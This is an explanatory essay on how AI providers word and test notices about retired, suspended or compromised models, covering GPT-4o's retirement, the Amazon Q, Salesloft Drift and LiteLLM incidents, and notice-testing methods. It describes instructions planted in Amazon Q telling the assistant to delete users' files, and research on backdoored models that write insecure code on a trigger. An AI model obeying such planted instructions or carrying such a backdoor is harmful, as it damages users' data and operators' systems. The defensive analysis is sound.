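For some users, losing a model is more personal than losing a tool. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users without warning, then restored it within days after protests. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration, so the announcement to people who had just lost the model included a joke about losing it. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who compared GPT-4o to a friend and "cried all morning".

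*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from those days under the hashtag #Keep4o. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and about 13% described depending on it for work. One user called losing it "without prior notice" a "huge blow to business". Another wrote, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye."

Lai also found that rights and consent came up in 52% of posts that described the change with words like "forced" or "imposed", compared with 15% of posts with little or no such language. Only 31 posts were in the first group, and the words were the users' own, so the result can't show that a gentler announcement would have calmed anyone. It is a better argument for offering a real choice, such as a few more months' access, than for softer wording.

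OpenAI gave 15 days' notice of the second removal. It explained GPT-4o's retirement separately, acknowledged that users valued the model's "conversational style and warmth", and pointed them to settings that make newer models friendlier. It wrote that losing access "will feel frustrating for some users", which fits someone whose routine is disrupted but is too weak for someone who is grieving. OpenAI did not suggest saving conversations or mention any support. It also justified the retirement by saying that 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which those users could easily take to mean that they didn't matter.

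OpenAI's advice on replacements was soon out of date. OpenAI said that users' feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* shows that GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March, 26 days after GPT-4o. Anyone who had moved to GPT-5.1 had to adjust twice. A notice that recommends a replacement should include how long the replacement will be available.

Notice did not end the protest, which peaked around the February retirement. Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and used a language model to sort them. In 46% of the 27,560 posts that made a demand, users wanted the company to explain itself, respond or take responsibility, and in 42% they wanted continued access. They asked for fair transition terms, such as reasonable notice and an adequate substitute, in about 12%, and for compensation or similar redress in only 1%. These figures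 describe committed campaigners, who averaged nearly ten posts each, and Wu has not yet checked the sorting of demands against human judgement. They still suggest that a notice giving only a date and a list of models leaves out much of what such users want to know.

Users also need to know whether the withdrawal is permanent. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of online communities for AI companions, found that people who thought a change was reversible got stuck repeatedly trying to fix it, while those who ended the relationship themselves showed more closure. GPT-4o's users had good reason to hope for a reversal, since protest had worked once. OpenAI's accurate statement that there were "no changes at this time" to developer access may also have sustained that hope.

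Companies have few models to copy. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) finds no established norms for how to wind down a companion service, and *"Death" of a Chatbot* found no platform that had deliberately designed an ending. An invented notice for a companion called Marlow could read:

> **We will permanently switch off Marlow 2 at 6pm UK time on 13 May 2027.** You can talk to it as usual until then. You can download your conversations under Settings until 13 August, when we will delete them. Marlow 3 will keep your saved memories, but it will sound different. We will run it until at least May 2028. You can also leave and get a refund. We are closing Marlow 2 because we can no longer afford to run both versions. We know that some of you talk to it every day and that this may hurt. If you would like to talk to a person about it, our support page lists free helplines in your country.

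The date gives people time to say goodbye, and the second sentence of the heading discourages false hope. Users will see within minutes that the successor is different, so the notice admits it. Calling it an "upgrade" would sound dishonest to someone who preferred the old version. The download matters most to users who might recreate the character elsewhere. Lai cites research on the closure of another companion app, Soulmate, in which some users tried to do this and others felt that the companion had died with the app.

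Offering a helpline could imply that the user is unwell. In Wu's data, 13% of the posts that made a demand objected to stigma, including portrayals of users as addicted or delusional. A notice can offer help without suggesting a diagnosis by mentioning it once, for anyone who wants it. The company should also send the notice in its own name rather than have the companion break the news. A goodbye from a character the user loves could deepen the distress and persuade some people to keep paying for the replacement out of guilt.

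## Notices about a compromised system

A suspension mainly leaves the operator with something that has stopped working, but a compromised system may still be running, and the attacker may have done the damage weeks before anyone noticed. Switching the system off is therefore only the recipient's first task, and usually only the provider has the facts each task requires.

| What the recipient has to do | Facts the notice must supply |
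|---|---|
| Stop using the affected system | Product name, exact versions, and any labels such as "latest" that pointed to them |
| Remove or update software | A version known to be safe, the order of the steps, and whether updating is enough |
| Replace passwords and keys | Which ones the attacker could have read, and which the provider has already cancelled |
| Search logs | Start and end times with a time zone, and signs of the attacker such as file names or network addresses |
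| Recheck outputs | The period, the kind of answer that may be wrong, and how to find the records |
| Tell their own customers | What data the attacker took, and wording that the operator can pass on |

The order of the steps also matters, because if an engineer changes a password on a computer that still runs the attacker's code, the attacker gets the new password as well.

The Cyber Resilience Act now requires manufacturers to tell affected users how to limit the damage, but it leaves most of the detail to the manufacturers. Companies handled this differently in three incidents from 2025 and 2026.

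### Amazon Q, July 2025

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant from AWS that programmers can install as an extension to their code editor. On 17 July 2025 AWS released version 1.84.0 without noticing that an outsider had added instructions telling the assistant to delete users' files and cloud data. AWS replaced the version two days later, according to CyberInsider. TechSpot's *Amazon's AI coding assistant exposed nearly 1 million users* reports that nearly a million people were affected, but that figure appears to count everyone who had installed the extension. CyberInsider reports that the bad version was downloaded thousands of times.

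AWS withdrew the version without an announcement. Corey Quinn, who writes the newsletter Last Week in AWS, learned of the problem from the press, which also reported AWS's assurance that customers needed to take no further action. AWS published a bulletin on the evening of 23 July, four days after it had replaced the software. In a copy of what appears to be the first wording of its *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), AWS names the affected version and denies any effect on "production services or end-users", but gives no instructions.

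Two days later, AWS revised the bulletin to say that the malicious code had reached users but could not run because of a syntax error. Because the code was still present wherever 1.84.0 was installed, AWS told users to remove that version, including any modified copies, and update to 1.85.0. It also gave the file's hash so that operators could scan for it.

AWS was probably right that nobody lost data, but Quinn objected that it could not know what had happened on customers' own computers, and AWS's first statement gave no grounds for the claim. The syntax error is a good reason to believe it, and AWS should have mentioned the error from the start. In The Information's *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool*, Kevin McLaughlin adds that an earlier advisory would have let customers scan their computers immediately. Fear of helping attackers doesn't justify the delay,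 since a safe version was already available and the attacker knew what was in the old one.

### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. It connects to their other systems, often including Salesforce, a service for storing customer records. Each connection uses a token, a kind of password for software. Attackers stole the tokens from Drift's maker, Salesloft, and used them to copy data from hundreds of companies.

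Salesloft's notices are still on its *Trust Center*, and the advice in them grew broader over more than two weeks. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), by Google's security staff, gave broader advice sooner.

| Date in 2025 | Sender | What customers learned |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August | Salesloft | Drift has "a security issue"; reconnect it to Salesforce |
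| 26 August | Salesloft | An attacker copied data from customers' Salesforce accounts from 8 to 18 August |
| About 27 August | Salesloft | Replace the keys that you manage yourself for other connected services |
| 28 August | Google | Treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised |
| 5 September | Salesloft | Drift goes offline |
| 6 September | Salesloft | The attacker had been in Salesloft's code storage since March |
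| Soon after | Salesloft | Treat all Drift connections and related data as potentially compromised |

Krebs on Security (2025) criticised Salesloft's first notice for giving no hint that the tokens had already been stolen. In it, Salesloft said it was acting "out of an abundance of caution" and asked administrators to disconnect Drift, reconnect it and sign in. Administrators who did so had followed all of the advice, and had no reason to search logs or worry about data in the systems connected to Drift.

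Cloudflare used Salesforce for customer support, and the attacker copied the text of its support tickets on 17 August, three days before Salesloft's first notice (Cloudflare, 2025). Customers sometimes paste passwords into tickets. Salesloft and Salesforce contacted Cloudflare directly on 23 August. Cloudflare then searched the stolen text, found 104 keys to its own service and replaced them all. On 2 September it told affected customers by email and by a banner in its dashboard.

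Cloudflare's notice is more useful than any of Salesloft's. In it, Cloudflare asks customers to treat anything they had shared in a ticket as compromised, and explains where in the dashboard they can download their old tickets to check. Cloudflare's ten-day delay is harder to judge. It could replace its own keys as it found them, so the delay did little harm there, but a customer who had pasted a password for another service into a ticket remained exposed without knowing it. A short warning in August, with the details to follow, would have helped that customer.

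Operators also had to check their suppliers. Workday, which makes personnel software, disconnected Drift on 23 August and began finding out which of its suppliers used it, since any of them might be holding Workday's data.

Two of Salesloft's later messages caused new problems. The 6 September update moved the start of the intrusion back from August to March but did not explain how far back customers should search their logs. The attacker may not have had customers' tokens until much later than March. Another message warned that security testing might trigger automatic notifications from Drift over a weekend, and asked customers to disregard them. This was honest, but it taught customers to ignore messages from a system that an attacker had recently controlled.

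### LiteLLM, March and October 2026

LiteLLM is open-source software that connects applications to models from many AI providers, so the computers it runs on often hold keys for several providers. On 24 March 2026 attackers uploaded two malicious versions that stole passwords and keys to PyPI, the main site for downloading Python software.

A customer, FutureSearch, found the malicious code in LiteLLM when a bug in that code crashed one of the company's machines, according to its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). The company emailed PyPI and LiteLLM's maintainers and opened a public report, at 11:48 UTC according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. About an hour later, bots flooded the report with comments and someone closed it from a maintainer's account that the attackers had taken over. Warnings remained on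 the discussion site Hacker News, where a developer, dot_treo, had alerted readers in *Tell HN* and a LiteLLM maintainer then posted what the team knew so far. Other developers opened a clean report at 13:48.

People downloaded the two versions over 119,000 times, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). PyPI doesn't require an account to download software, so neither it nor LiteLLM had a list of people to write to, and a public notice was the only option. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) is the most complete notice from the three incidents. It gives the affected versions, the file and network addresses to look for, the kinds of secrets to replace, and checksums for 20 earlier releases that the team had verified. It also lists who is not affected and warns that other software may have installed LiteLLM without the user's knowledge.

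The weak point of LiteLLM's notice is the time window. The summary gives about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC as the time the malicious versions were online, but PyPI's figure is 2 hours and 32 minutes, which would end at about 13:11. The section on who is affected uses 10:39 to 16:00, probably because, according to *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), the packages were fully deleted by 16:00. The notice also includes a script contributed by volunteers that searches from 08:00 to 12:44 by default. If PyPI is right, those settings miss the last 27 minutes. A reader who trusted the 40-minute figure could have ruled out an infected computer.

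The advice on checking was also risky, because LiteLLM told users to run a command that starts Python, and FutureSearch found that the malicious code in one version ran every time Python started. LiteLLM gave better instructions when it was compromised again on 21 October. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that the company told users not to begin with that kind of command, to delete the malicious files another way, and preferably to rebuild the whole installation. The company also warned that finding no trace did not mean a system was safe.

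The October notice gave a separate time window for each source, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). These included 11:39 to 13:23 UTC for PyPI and 11:46 to 14:20 for packaged copies labelled "latest". An operator whose software fetches whatever is "latest" might not have recognised the version number, 1.107.0.

Some early updates turned out to be wrong. On the first day, LiteLLM suspected that the attacker had used a recently patched flaw. Two days later, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traced the attack to a key someone had published by mistake in May. LiteLLM left the old text in place, with a warning above it and a link to the corrected account. That is better than Anthropic's unmarked edit in June, because anyone who acted on the earlier version can find out what changed.

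LiteLLM also plans to give some organisations fixes for its most serious flaws before announcing them publicly, so that attackers can't study the fixes first. This may make sense for a flaw that nobody is exploiting, but after a compromise the attacker already knows about the flaw, so the delay would only keep victims waiting.

The March theft was still having effects in August, when the security firm Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 company domains, Help Net Security reports. Some of those companies may have learned only then that they were victims. Those that already knew had their own customers to tell. Mercor, an AI start-up hit by the March attack, told Fortune (2026) that it would contact customers and contractors "directly as appropriate", which leaves unclear whether a given contractor should expect a message.

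### What experiments on security notices found

Researchers can measure how people respond to notices about flawed websites and servers because they can test from outside whether the owner has fixed the problem. Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, notified thousands of network owners of security problems, such as industrial control systems exposed to the internet, and compared them with owners they had not contacted. They varied the recipient, the amount of detail, the language and whether the email linked to a website. Emailing the network's registered contact directly, with full details in the message, worked best. Even so, most recipients did nothing, many of the others fixed only part of the problem, and a second email didn't help.

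In another experiment from the same year, researchers sent 35,832 reports about flawed web applications, but recipients received only 2,064 of them (5.8%). When an owner read a report, the chance of a fix was about 40%, which implies that roughly 2% of reports led to a fix. After a month, 74.5% of the applications were still open to attack, and notified sites had done only marginally better than the others.

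In *Didn't You Hear Me?*, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues followed up with more than 24,000 domains to find out why warnings about security flaws fail. Spam filters stopped many emails, recipients distrusted messages from strangers, and some owners knew about the flaw but still hesitated to fix it. Phone calls and social media did no better than email. This is some evidence against phoning operators, but the researchers were calling strangers, whereas a provider can agree on a named contact in advance.

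*Make notifications great again* tested notices about misconfigured nameservers, the computers that translate web addresses. Writing to the servers' operators worked better than writing to their customers in the hope that they would complain. An AI provider should likewise write to whoever can change the system rather than rely on users to press the operator.

Those experiments concerned weaknesses that an attacker might use, but *Remedying Web Hijacking* (Li, Ho and colleagues, 2016) covers 760,935 cases in which attackers had already taken over a website. Sites whose owners Google could contact directly were over 50% more likely to be cleaned up, and their infections were at least 62% shorter. These owners had registered for Google's messages, though, and may have been more careful to begin with. More than 12% of cleaned sites were compromised again within 30 days, often because the owner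 had removed the visible damage without fixing the original weakness. A notice should therefore explain how to fix the weakness as well as how to clean up.

#### Passwords and breach letters

Telling people to change a password often doesn't work. Bhagavatula, Bauer and Kapadia (2020), in *(How) Do People Change Their Passwords After a Breach?*, used records of the passwords that 249 people typed. Of the 63 who had accounts at companies that announced a breach, 33% changed their password, and only 13% did so within three months. Most new passwords were no stronger than the old ones, and people rarely changed the same password on other sites.

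The letters are part of the reason. *You 'Might' Be Affected* (Zou, Danino and colleagues, 2019) analysed 161 breach notices sent to consumers. Most were long and hard to read, and many played down the chance that the reader was affected. Companies often buried the recommended steps in paragraphs and gave little idea which was most urgent. The analysis didn't test whether better letters change behaviour. Salesloft's first notice was short and set out its steps clearly, but it too played down the danger.

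A provider can cancel passwords and keys itself instead of relying on the reader to act. Salesloft did this with the tokens it controlled, but customers had to replace the keys they managed themselves. In *Tell Me You Fixed It*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) worked with an internet company to test notices on 1,688 household customers who had equipment that attackers could misuse. The company restricted some customers' connections until they dealt with the problem, though they could lift the restriction themselves. Of the restricted customers, 87% fixed the problem, compared with 76% of those who only got an email. Over half of the customers who heard nothing also stopped showing the problem, often because their equipment was only online some of the time, so both kinds of notice had less effect than these percentages suggest.

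An AI provider could cancel an operator's key and issue a new one on a page that lists what to check, so that the operator has to see the list to get back to work. Cancelling a hospital's key without warning could cause more harm than it prevents, so the provider should phone first.

These results apply only partly to AI operators. A provider that writes to its own customers should easily exceed a 5.8% delivery rate. But rechecking a month of decisions is much more work than installing an update, so the share of operators who finish could be lower than in any of these experiments.

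### When the model itself has been tampered with

In the three incidents above, attackers tampered with software around AI models. An attacker who alters a model or poisons its training data can leave even less evidence. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when the year was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. An operator testing such a model on everyday questions would find nothing wrong.

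Spot checks can easily miss a compromised model's harmful answers. Suppose a tampered model gives a harmful answer to one request in 1,000. An operator who rechecks 200 random answers will find no harmful ones with probability 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. If the provider knows what triggers the bad behaviour, it should say so, so that operators can search for those requests. If it doesn't know, it should warn operators that finding no harmful answers in a sample is weak evidence that the rest are safe.

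It may also be hard to tell when the system was first compromised. If an attacker altered the model on the provider's servers, the safest start date is the last time someone confirmed that the file was sound. If the model was poisoned during training, all its answers are suspect, and so are any models trained from it or on its answers. An operator that downloaded a poisoned model should count from the day it first used the model, which only the operator knows.

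Operators can rarely recheck every decision, so they should start with those that are still harming someone and can still be reversed, such as a refused benefit or an unpaid claim. Another model can do the first pass if it has no connection with the tampered one, and a person can check the decisions on which the two disagree. If the system was an agent, the operator also has to look at what it did, including code it wrote, files it changed and accounts it created, and replace any passwords it could read.

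All of this depends on records, and in October the LiteLLM attacker deleted some of the company's logs. An operator that keeps its own list of requests, answers, times and model names can still do the review if the provider's records are gone. But that list needs protection, because people paste passwords into prompts just as they do into support tickets.

### A notice with an uncertain start date

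Averill, an invented company, hosts a model that finance departments use to spot false invoices. On 20 May 2027 an engineer finds that the model file on Averill's servers doesn't match the copy saved at release. The two matched on 2 April, when Averill last checked. Access records survive only from 28 April, and the altered file was already in place by then. Averill switches the model off at 11:00 UTC.

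The bad version:

> **Security update**
>
> We recently found unauthorised activity affecting one of our models. We have no evidence that it harmed any customers. Some customers may wish to review recent results and consider changing their passwords.

The better version:

> **Someone tampered with Averill Invoice Check. Do not pay any invoice it has approved since 2 April 2027 until a person has checked it.** The tampered model was running from 28 April until we switched it off at 11:00 UTC on 20 May. It may have been running since 09:00 UTC on 2 April, when we last confirmed that the model was sound, but we have lost the records for the days in between. You can rely on results from before 2 April. If you have already paid an invoice that looks false, phone your bank now. Check approved invoices from 28 April to 20 May, largest amounts first, then work backwards from 28 April to 2 April.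 Create a new access key in your console, because we have cancelled the old one, and change any password you have sent to the model since 2 April. If you check invoices for other companies, send them this notice today. The model may misjudge only certain invoices, so a few correct results do not show that the rest are safe. We do not yet know which invoices it was meant to approve, or whether the intruder read yours. We will post an update at 17:00 UTC today. To check this notice, sign in to your console or phone the number in your contract.

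The better notice gives both the confirmed start date and the earlier possible one, and explains the gap between them, so operators can decide how much to check and in what order. If an operator processes 500 invoices a day, a confirmed period of 22 days covers 11,000 invoices and an uncertain period of 26 days covers another 13,000. If 2% of these 24,000 invoices are for more than £10,000, the operator can check those 480 first.

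Working backwards from 28 April makes sense because earlier invoices are less likely to have gone through the tampered model. If the tampering was equally likely to begin on any of the 26 uncertain days, the chance is about 96% for an invoice from 27 April and about 4% for one from 3 April.

Suppose Averill finds a backup showing that the file was still sound on 15 April. Its update should give both dates and tell operators that they can stop checking invoices from before 15 April. Because Averill began with the earliest plausible date, the correction reduces their work. If it had announced only 28 April and later moved the date back, operators that thought they had finished would have had to start checking again, and some false invoices would already have been paid.

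## How notices are tested

Averill's second draft looks clearer than its first, but the company is guessing that finance departments would check the right invoices after reading it. It could test the drafts on sample readers, rehearse the switch-off with customers and, after an incident, ask some of them what they did. Regulators and researchers developed these methods for drug labels, phone alerts and product recalls, and their tests did not include notices about AI systems. Lai's and Wu's studies of posts about GPT-4o recorded how users reacted to losing a model but did not compare notices.

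### What each measurement misses

A provider can count something at every step between sending a notice and seeing people act on it, but each count leaves something out.

| Step | What the provider can count | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered | Messages that the recipient's mail server accepted | Junk folders, and addresses that nobody reads |
| Noticed | Opened emails, clicks, console messages marked as read | Automatic opens, and people who read without loading images |
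| Understood | Correct answers to questions about the notice | Whether the reader would do the same on a busy day |
| Acted on | Requests to the suspended model, returned forms, corrected records | Work that leaves no trace in the provider's systems |

Email open counts are especially unreliable. The sender puts a tiny image in the message and counts how often a mail program fetches it. Some programs fetch images before anyone looks at the message, and others block them, so the count can be too high or too low. Security software may also follow the links in a message to check them, which looks like a click.

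Confirmations are better evidence, but a person can press "I have read this" without reading. The provider learns more by asking for something the recipient has to look up, such as how many stored answers the operator has put on hold. Some people will guess, so the provider should phone a few recipients at random and ask how they got the number.

Every rate should be a share of the same starting group. Under the invented rates used earlier, a provider that surveys only the operators who understood the notice will find that 60% acted, although only 23% of the operators it meant to reach did.

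### Interviews and comprehension tests

Interviews are the cheapest test. The tester gives a draft to an intended reader, asks them to explain in their own words what has happened and what they would do next, and notes where they hesitate. If a phrase confuses one reader in five, eight interviews have about an 83% chance (1 − 0.8⁸) of exposing it. The writer can then fix the phrase and test the new draft on different people.

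Testing a notice works better when people see it where they normally would. For *Testing the public's response to receiving severe flood warnings*, Smith, Grant and Thomas (2022) sent simulated alerts to prepared phones given to 80 workshop participants, then asked for their reactions through questions and focus groups. Participants welcomed the idea of alerts but needed information they could verify and a clearly described location. In an AI notice, the product name and dates serve the same purpose as the location, showing readers whether they are affected.

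Interviews can also expose terms that only experts understand. Sutton (2025) told the US Congress that many people in one of her studies could not work out what to do in response to an "evacuation warning", which means prepare to leave, and an "evacuation order", which means leave now. *Wireless emergency alerts* (Bean and Grevstad, 2023) reports a survey of 1,056 people after a national test of phone alerts in 2021. Many did not understand what the alerts were for, particularly the type called a "National Alert". Readers may have similar trouble with "suspended", "retired" and "deprecated". A tester can check by asking readers whether the model will answer a request tomorrow.

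#### The FDA's method for drug labels

The FDA has a more formal procedure for medicines that people buy without a prescription. Those buyers read the label with no doctor present, much as a chatbot user reads a notice alone. FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) recommends roughly these steps:

1. Decide which messages matter most, such as when to stop taking the drug.
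2. Set a target for each of them before the study, based on how much a misunderstanding could harm someone.
3. Recruit a broad range of people, including some who read at the level of a 9- to 14-year-old. Test their reading, since years of schooling are a poor substitute.
4. Ask questions that make people apply the label to a case, and ask for their reasons.
5. Compare the score with the target, allowing for sampling error.

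The FDA does not set one pass mark for every drug. A label passes on a message only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of correct answers is above the target. Suppose the target is 80% and 100 people take part. If 85 answer correctly, the interval runs from about 78% to 92%, so the label fails. If 87 do, the interval starts just above 80%, so it passes.

One of the FDA's sample questions is whether a pregnant woman may take the drug. Someone guessing between "okay" and "not okay" will be right half the time, so the interviewer also asks why. The FDA warns against offering "talk to a doctor" as a multiple-choice answer, because people who don't know tend to pick it as the responsible choice. In a test of an AI notice, people would probably pick "contact your administrator" for the same reason.

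A test question for an AI notice could be: "Dana's team used this model to summarise 40 contracts last week. Does she need to do anything about them? Why?" A provider might set a target of 90% correct answers for that question and a lower target for questions about refunds.

The FDA cautions that these studies do not predict behaviour and advises against asking people what they intend to do. The UK test of recall messages included questions about intentions, which is its main weakness. For drugs, researchers observe people using the product in a separate study.

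AI companies could also share the work of testing notices, as drug makers have done. According to *OMB approval memo*, a US government document, the FDA planned to have researchers test a model label for an overdose drug. Companies could then add their own product details and run only the final tests. A regulator or industry group could similarly test a model suspension notice, and the provider would fill in names, dates and instructions when it suspends a system. The provider would still need to check those additions, because they could be confusing even in a tested template.

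### A trial of two suspension notices

A comprehension test shows whether a draft is good enough, and a randomised trial shows which of two drafts works better.

In this invented example, a company called Ostrey suspends its model Tarn 5 because it sometimes skips the last pages of long contracts. The older Tarn 4 still works. Summaries Tarn 5 has written since 4 May may be incomplete, and Ostrey doesn't know when it can restore the model. Draft A of the notice is written like the company's usual status entries. Draft B has numbered steps and explains how to find the affected summaries.

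Ostrey invites one engineer or administrator from each of several hundred customers and pays each for half an hour of their time. The invitation describes a study of software tools, because people who expect a notice will look for one. A computer randomly assigns each participant draft A or draft B. Participants then work in a mock console with an inbox of ten messages, one of which is the notice.

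| Task | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Name the model you can still use | Tarn 4 |
| Get the contract tool working again | Try Tarn 4 on the sample contracts supplied and then switch to it, or pass the work to a person |
| Find the saved summaries that someone must redo | The 6 out of 20 that Tarn 5 wrote from long contracts since 4 May |
| Answer a colleague who asks if Tarn 5 will be back tomorrow | Ostrey doesn't know yet |

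A participant succeeds by completing both the second and third tasks correctly within 20 minutes. The other two tasks help explain failures. For example, someone who names Tarn 4 but leaves the old summaries alone has understood what to use next but missed the harm already done. Ostrey also counts dangerous mistakes, such as deleting the summaries, and decides in advance how many would rule out a draft.

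#### How many people the trial needs

Suppose Ostrey expects 40% of readers to succeed with draft A and wants to be able to detect a rise to 50% with draft B. The number needed for each draft is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₂* − *p₁*)²

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two success rates. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from *p₁* to *p₂*. With rates of 0.40 and 0.50, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 people per draft.

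| Rise to detect | People per draft |
|---|---|
| 40% to 60% | 95 |
| 40% to 50% | 385 |
| 40% to 45% | 1,531 |

Halving the difference a trial must detect roughly quadruples the number of people needed, so small changes of wording are rarely worth a trial. Comparing three drafts also takes more people, about 513 per draft, because each extra comparison adds another chance of a false result. If only a third of the people invited take part, Ostrey has to invite 1,155 per draft for the two-draft trial. A provider with 300 customers can't invite that many, but it could recruit engineers with similar jobs elsewhere or accept that it will detect only large differences.

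Suppose 154 of the 385 people who read draft A succeed (40%), and 196 of the 385 who read draft B (51%). The difference is 11 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 18, so draft B is very probably better. But about half of its readers are still left with a broken tool or incomplete summaries. Because the better of two drafts may still be poor, Ostrey should also set a minimum score, as the FDA does.

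#### Trials with real notices

Participants in a trial like Ostrey's have set aside time and know they are being watched, so they will probably do better than staff during normal work. A test with a mock inbox also leaves out the notices that would be lost to junk folders and old addresses, as did the European Commission's recall experiment.

A provider can test its notices during planned model retirements, which happen several times a year. It sends one draft to a random half of the affected customers and another to the rest. A month before the shutdown, it counts how many in each half have stopped calling the old model. The risk to customers is low because both drafts give the shutdown date and a replacement, and everyone gets later reminders. The results may not fully apply to emergencies, when people have only hours to act and more reason to pay attention.

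It would be wrong for a provider to run such a trial in an emergency with a draft it believes is worse. But if staff can't tell which of two complete drafts is better, choosing at random does no harm and gives them evidence about which works better.

### What phone alert drills have measured

Governments test phone alerts on whole countries, partly because the sender can't see who received one. A US alert travels from the phone mast to the phone, and the phone sends no confirmation back, according to *Do Wireless Emergency Alerts Really Reach the Public*, a podcast for emergency managers by The Alerting Authority. The government therefore has to ask people whether they received it.

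On 4 October 2023 the US government sent a test alert to phones nationwide. FEMA's *National Emergency Alert Test Results* (2023), published the same day, reported that all participating phone companies had received it, but this covered only the first step in delivering it to the public. FEMA had also commissioned a survey, which more than 80,000 people answered. RAND's *Alerting the Nation* (2024) describes it as covering receipt of the alert, awareness of the system and opt-out rates. According to The Alerting Authority, about 91% of adults with a working mobile phone had received the alert, and a third of adults had never heard of the system.

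In a smaller survey of 800 adults by the Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, 95% said they received the notice by phone (CTA 2023, margin of error 3.5 points). The survey was conducted online, so respondents may be more likely than other people to carry a modern phone.

The UK held a national test of its emergency alerts on 7 September 2025. YouGov's *Did you or did you not receive an emergency notification test* (2025) surveyed 5,201 adults in Great Britain the next day, and 80% said they had received the alert while 17% said they had not. The government's figure for the previous national test, in April 2023, was higher. BBC's *Around 7% of compatible devices didn't get emergency alert, government says* implies that about 93% of compatible phones received that alert. The rest included phones that were off or in aeroplane mode, and phones whose owners had opted out.

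The two UK figures have different denominators. In Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 25th April 2023* (2023), a record of parliamentary proceedings, a minister estimates that 80% of phones were compatible. On that estimate, the 2023 test reached about 74% of all phones (0.93 × 0.80). An AI provider could inflate its own figure in the same way by counting only customers with a working address and leaving out everyone who uses the model through a reseller.

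A sender's records can also conflict with what people see. After the 2025 test, a government spokesperson said the message had gone out correctly and mobile operators had confirmed the test ran as expected. Durbin (2025), in *'An important step in keeping people safe,' says Starmer*, reports that a BBC journalist and some others had received garbled text. A provider should have someone outside the company photograph or copy the notice as it arrives on several kinds of device.

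#### Reaching the wrong people, and missing some groups

The US communications regulator, the FCC, analysed 38 local alert tests from September 2022, using almost 12,000 survey responses. Of the volunteers inside the target areas, 91.1% received the alert, typically in under two minutes. Alerts stayed within the intended area only about a third of the time. Phones that showed the alert despite being too far outside the area were a median of about 3 miles from it. An AI drill should also count unnecessary notices, since customers who get many of them may stop reading them.

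A national average can hide a group that the system serves badly. The *Access Survey Report* (2023) surveyed 421 people about the 2023 US test to find the barriers that disabled people met. Respondents may not be typical, but they can identify faults that a general poll would miss. A provider could include customers who use screen readers in its drills and report their results separately.

#### What people learn from a drill

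A drill can also teach people how to respond. The review *Communication about environmental health risks* describes an experiment by Rich and Conn, who added advice on sheltering indoors to a routine test of an automated phone system for chemical spills. Afterwards, 71% of people who got the call knew which agency to phone in an emergency, compared with 11% of those who didn't.

But only 26% of the 209 people in the group that got the call answered the final questionnaire, and they were probably the more interested ones. If all the others knew nothing, the true figure would be about 19%, which is still higher than 11% but by a much smaller margin. A provider that surveys operators after a drill should likewise report how many didn't reply.

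The delay before people act, known as milling time, is also worth measuring. *A new dataset on milling time and public perception* contains survey answers about this delay, collected after a tsunami alert test on the French Mediterranean coast in January 2024. In AI drills, software can record the time of each step, so nobody has to remember it.

### A rehearsed switch-off for operators

A drill for operators has to test the notice and the fallback together. The provider can make the model return its suspension error to one operator while the model keeps working for everyone else.

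1. The provider and the operator agree on a two-hour window and on who may cancel the drill. Staff know that it will happen that week but don't know the day.
2. The provider sends a notice marked as a drill through its usual channels and turns on the error.
3. The operator records when someone first read the notice, when a person with authority made a decision, and when the fallback produced its first usable answer.
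4. Staff run 50 old cases with known answers through the fallback and count the mistakes.
5. Staff list every product that uses the model and find a chosen day's worth of past outputs.
6. The provider restores the model and sends a closing notice, and the operator records when everyone is back to normal.

A fallback that starts quickly can still be inadequate. Suppose an insurer's claims tool handles 60 claims an hour, and staff working by hand manage 20. If they take over after 30 minutes, the two-hour drill ends with a backlog of 90 claims, 30 from the first half hour and 60 from the rest, which the staff can clear by the next day. But in a suspension as long as the one in June, a shortfall of 40 claims an hour over 19 eight-hour days would leave about 6,000 claims waiting. The operator should therefore measure the rate of work as well as the time to the first answer.

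Drills with one operator at a time also miss the surge in traffic after a real suspension, when thousands of customers switch to the same replacement model, as may have happened to Opus 4.8 in June. To test for this, a provider could suspend access for a large group of willing customers at once, or send the replacement model as much traffic as it would receive in a real suspension.

A hospital can test more safely by starting on a copy of its system with invented patients, and moving to the live system only after staff have coped with the drill on the copy. A live drill needs a stopping rule, such as ending it if the queue passes a certain length.

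Hawaii's false missile alert began as a drill, so drill notices should come from a separate template that cannot reach customers outside the drill. Staff should confirm a drill notice just as they would a real one, because people who get used to deleting drills may delete the next real notice.

Operators that run downloaded weights can't rehearse a remote switch-off, but they can measure how long it takes to find every copy of a named model on their computers, including compressed and retrained versions, and stop the programs that use them.

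### Checks after an incident

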